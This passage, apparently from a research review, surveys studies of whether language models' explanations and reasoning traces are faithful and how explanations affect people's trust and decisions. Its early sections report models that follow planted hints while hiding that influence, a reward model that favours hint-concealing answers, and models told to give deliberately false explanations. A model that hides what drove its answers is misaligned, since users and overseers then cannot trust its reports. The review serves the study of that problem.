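A chatbot can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, and many language models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers often test these texts by adding something to the question that could sway the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, followed hints without mentioning them.

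Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example of how the test works:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which culture built temple mounds. It correctly chooses A, Mississippian.
2. The researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam, and ask again.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. Models switched without a hint only 1 to 5 per cent of the time.
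4. A second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it admits the professor's influence.

Responses from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned the influence of a professor's hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a related model without that training. One unfaithful response asserted that the Hohokam were known for temple mounds and agriculture, without mentioning the professor's influence. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

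Chua and Evans also found a possible reason why models leave hints out. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer. When the researchers used GPT-4o in this role, it gave higher scores to responses that hid the hint than to ones that admitted it. Herman had warned of this effect in designs that aim for approval. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for the reward models that developers use.

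Results from hint tests vary a lot with the details of the test. Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types of hint and got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. To explain the higher figure, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies.

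The choice of judging method alone can change how faithful a model's reasoning appears. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights and collected 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the overall rate of admission was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and then passed unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For hints from a professor, the first method gave 53.9 per cent and the second gave 97.3 per cent. Part of this gap probably arises because a model can mention the professor and still falsely present its answer as independent.

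A keyword search also found mentions of hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A keyword count is not enough to support that inference, especially as final answers are often short. But someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

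A high rate of admitting to a hint's influence is not always a sign of faithfulness, since a model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100 per cent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) therefore included equal numbers of cases in which the hint had and had not mattered. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain other models' verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had given an opinion. It attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, so it was right in half the cases.

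Hint tests also cover only one influence, which the researchers chose, and they work only on models that it can mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this makes the tests less informative as models improve.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness without a hint in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had language models classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the same model. If its answer changed, the edit was a faithful account of what would have changed the original answer.

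Across ten models from two families, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Telling a model to identify the key reasons for its answer before editing made its explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often.

### Predicting a model's other answers

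Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by simulatability, or how much they help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

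normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 33 per cent. A gain of 0 means the explanations do not help, and a negative gain means they mislead the predictor on average.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. The similar cases came from real datasets, which avoids the strange inputs that deletion creates. Explanations helped for every model, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent and accuracy increases of 4 to 11 percentage points.

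Explanations misled all five predictors about 7 per cent of the time for leading models of the period, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 15 per cent of the time for the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

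The average gain is good evidence that these explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they describe what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations written by a model from a different family that had reached the same answer. Normalised gains fell only slightly, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family. Across the five families, the gains were 88 to 95 per cent as large as those from the model's own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could have guessed. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves, which may be right.

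Models also sometimes give different answers to the same question, so even a perfect explanation would not allow perfect prediction. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the question, so Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that it makes existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. Mayne and colleagues measured it for one model, Qwen3-32B, and estimated that inconsistency limited the possible gain to 77.8 per cent. The actual gain was 35.6 per cent, so inconsistency was not the main problem.

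Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result with more varied questions, many from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour, edited the prompt in several ways and collected 30 responses to each version. One model misread the range of a short computer function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the mistakes.

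Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models, one small and one very large, to explain their own surprising behaviour. The explanations did not help any of five predictors foresee which edits would change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. The earlier study used short lists of facts with two possible answers, while these prompts were open-ended and the behaviour was unusual or mistaken. The investigator deliberately selected surprising cases, so the result may not apply to ordinary answers, although people often ask for an explanation because an answer surprised them.

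Similar failures occur in reasoning traces without any planted hint. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, a small Qwen model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models on the investigator's findings to see if their explanations would improve. The new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, which did better with the original conversation alone, so the same explanation can score well or badly depending on the reader. All the readers in both studies were language models. A person might miss a clue that a language model would use, or stop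 reading a long explanation before reaching it.

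## Experiments on what users understand and decide

Researchers who distrust satisfaction ratings usually recommend measuring how people perform. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, recommends looking at people's results and how well they recover from a system's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

Performance can mean how well people predict what the system will do, or how often they make the right decision with its help. These are different skills. Someone who knows that a lender decides by postcode can predict all its decisions without being able to tell whether an applicant will repay a loan.

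### Better understanding without more trust

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well 199 people understood an algorithm for university admissions. The algorithm added up weighted facts about each applicant, such as test scores, and placed the applicant in one of four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

Each participant saw one of five web pages, assigned at random. The control page listed only the facts that the algorithm considered. On the two interactive pages, people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while the two static pages showed a fixed set of applicants. One interactive page and one static page were also "white-box", with a chart of how much each fact contributed to the decision.

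Participants then took a 12-question quiz about the algorithm. Anyone can guess that better grades help an applicant, so the researchers hid the names of some attributes. For example, participants had to say what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70, which they could know only if they had learned how the algorithm treated it. The table shows the average results, with understanding and trust rated from 1 to 7.

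| Page | Quiz score out of 12 | Own rating of understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.46 |
| Static, no chart | 5.18 | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| Static, with chart | 5.97 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.94 | 5.34 | 4.70 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.50 | 5.39 | 4.51 |

Every page except the static one without a chart produced significantly higher quiz scores than the control. The charts added about one correct answer on average but did not significantly raise people's ratings of their own understanding, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the charts' benefit.

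Trust did not differ significantly between the pages, but with about 40 people per page, a modest rise is still possible. The 95 per cent interval for the largest difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 points. Some participants disliked the idea of a machine making the decision at all, and explaining how it worked was unlikely to change that.

An interactive page could expose lender A's false message, as long as it ran the lender's real model. Cheng and colleagues did not test a misleading page, but such a page should lower quiz scores, because the correct answers depend on what the algorithm does.

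### A clear model whose mistakes were harder to correct

Understanding a model well does not always lead to good decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The simplest version of the model used two facts, adding 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot. Some people saw these weights (the "clear" model), and others saw only the predictions (the "black box"). Another version used eight facts. The versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the display differed. The clear display was completely faithful because it showed the model itself.

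In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two errors:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

People who saw the clear two-fact model had the smallest simulation error on ordinary apartments. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-fact black box. Most people would have done better by copying the model. People who saw the clear two-fact model also reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

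The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is probably far more than a buyer would pay. People who could see the weight for bathrooms stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw the black box, even though seeing the weight should have made the mistake easy to spot. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

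In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before learning about the model, and the clear model no longer made the mistake harder to correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model did harm when participants got no warning, but it made no significant difference when they did.

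The harm therefore depended on the procedure, but the clear model did not make mistakes easier to correct in any of the four experiments. Its weights were useful to the researchers, who had used them to work out which apartments the model would overprice, much as an engineer might use a faithful explanation for debugging.

### The explanation people trusted more led to more mistakes

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two kinds of performance. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right three quarters of the time. Its explanations either showed four pictures of meals it treated as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

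In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, people made their own judgments about the meals, 65 of them with help from the AI's answers and explanations. Every participant included in the table saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar pictures | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
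| Judging meals: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging meals: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted picture explanations more when they had to predict the AI's decisions, but trusted ingredient lists more when they had to judge the meals. The lists also made them significantly worse at overruling the AI's mistakes. A designer who chose the explanation people trusted more when judging meals would therefore have chosen the one that misled them more.

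This problem is not visible in average accuracy because the AI was usually right. People judged about 74 per cent of meals correctly with the pictures (0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63) and 73 per cent with the lists.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study the explanations to predict the AI, but can skip them when they only have to judge a meal. Checking a list of ingredients may take more thought than noticing that a picture of sweet potato fries doesn't match a plate of churros. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, eight preferred the pictures.

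People in the experiment who saw explanations also judged more meals correctly, at 74 per cent compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answers. This evidence is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Only 19 people were in the group without explanations, and the researchers seem to have treated about 2,000 answers as independent in the test, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. However, they repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

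### Better results from agreeing more often

Explanations can improve people's decisions without improving their reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies reporting a benefit, the AI alone would usually have done better than the person and the AI together, though they thought Bilgic and Mooney's book study was a possible exception. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

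A simple formula shows the problem:

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × h

Suppose an AI is right in 87 per cent of cases, and people are right in 51 per cent of the cases where they don't adopt its answer. An impressive but useless explanation leads them to adopt the AI's answer in 70 per cent of cases instead of 50, with the same increase whether the AI is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy then rises from 69 to 76 per cent. If the AI's accuracy and people's accuracy in the other cases were equal, overall accuracy would not change.

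Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words that supported its answer reached 88 per cent. In all three tasks, people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

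For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to improve people's accuracy when the answer was right and reduce it when the answer was wrong. For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The paper's conclusion that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, therefore fits the beer and law tasks better than the book task.

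In the review tasks, some people saw highlights that LIME had calculated from the classifier, while others saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked because they were convincing. The researcher's phrases had no connection to how the classifier worked. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but more people found the researcher's phrases useful (53 against 38 per cent for beer, and 50 against 40 per cent for books). With about 100 people per group, chance could easily explain the gap for books but not the one for beer. The comparison does not isolate faithfulness, because the researcher's phrases may also have been better chosen or easier to read. But it shows that people can prefer explanations unconnected to the model without making better decisions.

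Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people rather than just convince them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found no improvement in people's decisions from explanations that language models wrote to persuade them.

Researchers can also mistake the benefit of an AI's advice for the benefit of its explanation. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They asked 300 people to predict either who had a high income or who would reoffend. A third had no AI, a third saw only the AI's predictions, and a third saw each prediction with a short rule stating which facts were enough to produce it.

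On the income data, people who saw AI predictions did significantly better than people without AI, whether or not the predictions were explained. Adding explanations made no significant difference. If the researchers had left out the group with unexplained predictions, they could easily have credited the explanations for the improvement. On the reoffending data, AI predictions made no significant difference, with or without explanations. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI predictions were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

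### What the meta-analyses found

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, statistically combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose from fixed options. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but explanations added only a small gain over the advice alone, a comparison that covered 7,706 people. Studies with a higher risk of bias from weak design or reporting tended to find larger effects, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

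Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, suggest that explanations might help more if people could learn from their mistakes. They re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined in 2024, using a measure called synergy:

synergy = (performance of people with AI − performance of the better of the two alone) / standard deviation

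Average synergy was −0.31 (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11) when people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, and 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48) when they saw both. With feedback, people could learn when an explanation was a sign that the AI had made a mistake.

The idea is plausible, but only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues told people after every answer whether it was correct, and still found no clear gain from explanations. Synergy also compares people who have AI with whichever of the two does better alone, not explained advice with unexplained advice, so positive synergy does not show that explanations caused it. People judging beer reviews achieved positive synergy with just a confidence score.

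### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the program. If the program draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. Even a program that is often wrong can then help, because people can accept the routes that work and solve the other mazes themselves. However, a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out.

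Most tasks in XAI experiments do not let people use the explanation to check whether the model's answer is correct. If a classifier highlights the praise in a film review, the reader does not know whether the review is positive overall, because a decisive complaint may come later. But a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can show where Einstein was born.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where they did, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed explanations producing this result. Such a neat split is suspicious because deciding which explanations allow verification takes judgement, and Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves. One of the five successes, a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also in doubt. The earlier paper by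 Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote, listed it among the studies in which people with AI had not outperformed the AI alone.

Explanations may also help when they do not let people verify the AI's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much useful information an explanation adds to what people already know. Its re-analysis of a study on positive and negative texts found that the explanations added very little. In a study on deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved decisions, although Fok and Weld think explanations do not allow verification in this task. The two findings are compatible because Fok and Weld use a higher standard, which requires people with AI to outperform the AI alone.

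Fok and Weld also object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the AI turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI recommends approving both, but only one repays. By this definition, the lender should have followed the advice for one and rejected it for the other, though nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the lender followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or the lender's own judgement.

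### A false account can prove a true answer

Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, verification matters more than faithfulness. In the maze example, suppose a program answers "yes" for every maze with a blue border, because most of the blue-bordered mazes in its training data had a way out. A second program then finds a route and draws it. The first program didn't use this route to reach its answer, so the route is not a faithful explanation of how that program works. But it proves that the answer is right, and anyone who checks it will make the correct decision. By contrast, lender A could show a loan officer its exact formula, which would be completely faithful, but the officer still couldn't tell from it whether the applicant will repay.

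Good decisions are therefore better evidence of an explanation's usefulness than user satisfaction is, but they are not evidence that the explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation also showed.

Faithfulness matters more when people use an explanation to judge what a system will do next. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's abilities over time. Someone who has checked ten correct routes may conclude that the first program can solve mazes, and then trust it when there is no route to check. A researcher could reveal the misunderstanding by asking this person what the program will answer for a blue-bordered maze with no way out. They would probably predict "no", but the program would output "yes".

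## Experiments with the explanations and reasoning traces of language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they do this because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. The reasons sound fluent whether the answer is right or wrong, and few readers can compare them with how the model reached the answer.

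### Traces, summaries and arguments written afterwards

Along with an answer, users may see the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it or a post-hoc explanation. The model produces each word from the question and everything written so far, so the trace can affect the answer. However, tests with planted hints have shown that a trace can leave out things that influenced the answer. A second model often writes the summary and may drop or distort parts of the trace. A post-hoc explanation may come from the model that answered or from a different one that has seen only the question and the answer.

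In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of their models' reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces are available.

One of their examples is a calculus problem. In the raw trace, the model finds a useful symmetry, expresses doubt about whether the rule applies, proves it again, does the calculation and then works out how to format its answer. The summary mentions the symmetry but skips most of the calculation. The post-hoc explanation sets out the working in textbook order. All three use the same standard method, so a post-hoc explanation can match the model's method even if its writer never saw the model's reasoning.

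Many users think a language model's explanations and reasoning traces describe how the system works. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, some because it had listed steps and others because it had cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

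### The account people found most helpful came from a different model

Palod and colleagues tested all three kinds of text on high-school graduates, with 25 people in each of five groups. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

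One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the raw trace, GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the post-hoc arguments from the question and the answer alone.

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the post-hoc arguments, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided ones, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the raw traces. Participants most often found the post-hoc arguments helpful, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote them with no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers.

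The gap of 26.5 percentage points between post-hoc arguments and raw traces is probably not due to chance. The gap is about twice its standard error even if we count each person as giving one answer instead of eight. But the texts differed in more than their origin. The traces were long and repetitive, while the instructions limited the post-hoc arguments to 250 words. The summaries were just as short, but the calculus example suggests that they could omit the working. Participants may have been rating how easily they could follow a route to the answer, whether or not the model took it. The result shows that asking people whether a text explains the model's process does not measure faithfulness, but not that people prefer false accounts to equally clear true ones.

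The ratings also depended on whether people believed the answer. They accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and 35.6 per cent of the others. Because they judged the answer first, they may have called a trace unhelpful simply because the answer looked wrong to them. When people found a trace helpful, 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct, compared with 66.7 per cent when they did not.

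### Explanations that a model wrote to be false

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) compared a model's ordinary explanations with deliberately false ones. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who wanted help with headlines. GPT-3.5 suggested headlines in several response styles. In some, it explained its reasoning before or after the headline. In others, it followed an instruction to give an explanation that differed from its true reasoning. In another, it gave no reasons and only claimed to have thought deeply.

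Participants first rated each response separately on a five-point scale. Average ratings were close to 4, and trust did not differ significantly between the styles. When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the deliberately false explanations significantly below the ordinary ones, though still above responses that only claimed to have thought deeply.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trust responses equally when they see them one at a time, and Palod and colleagues repeat this conclusion. But a non-significant difference between ratings crowded near the top of a scale does not establish equal trust. The rankings differ more clearly, though faithfulness may not be the reason. A model that has to invent false reasons may write odder ones, and one of the false styles justified the headline by citing randomly chosen articles.

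Sharma and colleagues didn't check whether the ordinary explanations were faithful either, and they acknowledge assuming that GPT-3.5 was describing its real reasoning. If it often wasn't, the experiment compared explanations the model had been told to make false with explanations that were often false anyway. The experiment is still useful evidence about methods, because the rankings revealed differences that separate ratings of the same responses had missed, though in ordinary use people usually see one response at a time.

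### Can people follow a reasoning trace?

Someone who misunderstands how the parts of a model's reasoning depend on each other will get little use from even a complete record of what it wrote. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the removed one.

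Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each, they had to choose which of four marked sentences would change the later sentence if removed. Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to say what it should find first. The earlier sentence that repeats the distance is an obvious choice, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the problem.

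The example also suggests a limit to the result. Someone could understand that 3 × 3 × 60 makes 540 metres and still fail this question, because the question is about what the model writes next rather than why it gets 540. Levy and colleagues treat identifying these dependencies as necessary to understand the model's process. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know what influenced the text, but a user may only want to know which method produced the answer.

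In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice faults in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 people read one moral scenario with a picture, a verdict and a language model's reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

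| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

In Park and colleagues' study, readers' trust was closely correlated with their agreement with the verdict. Trust was also about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. So readers did not ignore these flaws, although Park and colleagues write that people often base their trust on agreement regardless of them. The first question had told readers to look for errors, so people using a chatbot might notice fewer.

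Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect, and an unmentioned hint should be even harder to detect. A missing step leaves a gap in the argument, but a trace can leave out the influence of a professor's opinion and still give a complete argument for the professor's answer.

The style of the text also affects readers. Park and colleagues found that words such as "definitely" made people less likely to report errors but did not significantly change their trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that emphasised expertise, or no thoughts. Trust and perceived empathy differed significantly between the versions. Designers can therefore use displayed thinking to shape impressions of a chatbot, even if it does not help people understand how the chatbot works.

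### Explanations and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues also measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The last column of the table gives their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
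| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues claim that traces and post-hoc arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation, but their own table shows that false trust was highest with no explanation. Traces barely changed how often participants accepted wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones by nearly 15 percentage points. Post-hoc arguments raised acceptance of both, but only by about 4 points for wrong answers. Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was high without explanations because participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own, which may be true but means that the explanations helped.

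They also describe two-sided arguments as the only text that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did without an explanation. But summaries did both too, by smaller margins. Among people who thought they could solve a problem with more time, the rate of false trust was 51.0 per cent without an explanation and 44.9 per cent with summaries, which was the highest rate for any type of explanation.

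Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than roughly 13 or 14 points could easily be due to chance. Only the two largest rises in the acceptance of right answers reach that size, and they would be less certain if we allowed for how similar each person's judgements are. The study is therefore weak evidence for ranking the explanations by how well they help people judge answers.

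The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right. Traces and two-sided arguments both led to about 60 per cent correct judgements when half the answers were wrong. Suppose the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI was right 90 per cent of the time:

correct judgements = 0.9 × right answers accepted + 0.1 × wrong answers rejected

This gives 72 per cent for traces and 66 per cent for two-sided arguments. People would probably accept more answers from a more reliable system, so these figures are only illustrative. But an explanation that makes people more sceptical is most useful when the AI is often wrong.

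Kim and colleagues found clearer evidence that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. In their main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied and had none. The table gives the percentages who agreed with Theta and who were satisfied.

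| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Satisfied when right | Satisfied when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 65.6 | 52.9 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 74.4 |

(Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

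Explanations more than doubled the share of satisfied participants, and by almost the same amount for right and wrong answers. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with only an explanation averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When responses with and without sources are combined, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from about 73 to 80 per cent.

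This is strong evidence that people can be equally satisfied with explanations of true and false answers, at least when they don't know the subject. Kim and colleagues did not test faithfulness, because they produced the explanations by giving ChatGPT an answer, true or false, and asking why it was correct. ChatGPT had not chosen the answer, so its explanation could not describe how it had done so.

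Participants also saw one fixed response and could not continue the conversation. Records of real conversations avoid this problem, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records mostly show what users write next, not what they believe or decide.

Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which a total of 301 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The model wrote the explanations in response to a second prompt, after it had chosen its answer.

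The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate. If someone gave two right answers estimates of 90 and 60 per cent, and two wrong answers 70 and 50 per cent, the right answer would have the higher estimate in three of the four pairs, for a score of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

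People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people significantly more confident, but people scored only 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single statement of the model's confidence.

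### Information that helps people judge an answer

A model's statement of confidence can help people if it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. The researchers then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the models' accuracy were closer to the truth.

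Here a faithful statement of the model's confidence helped people judge the model, even though the rest of the explanation may not have been faithful. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's.

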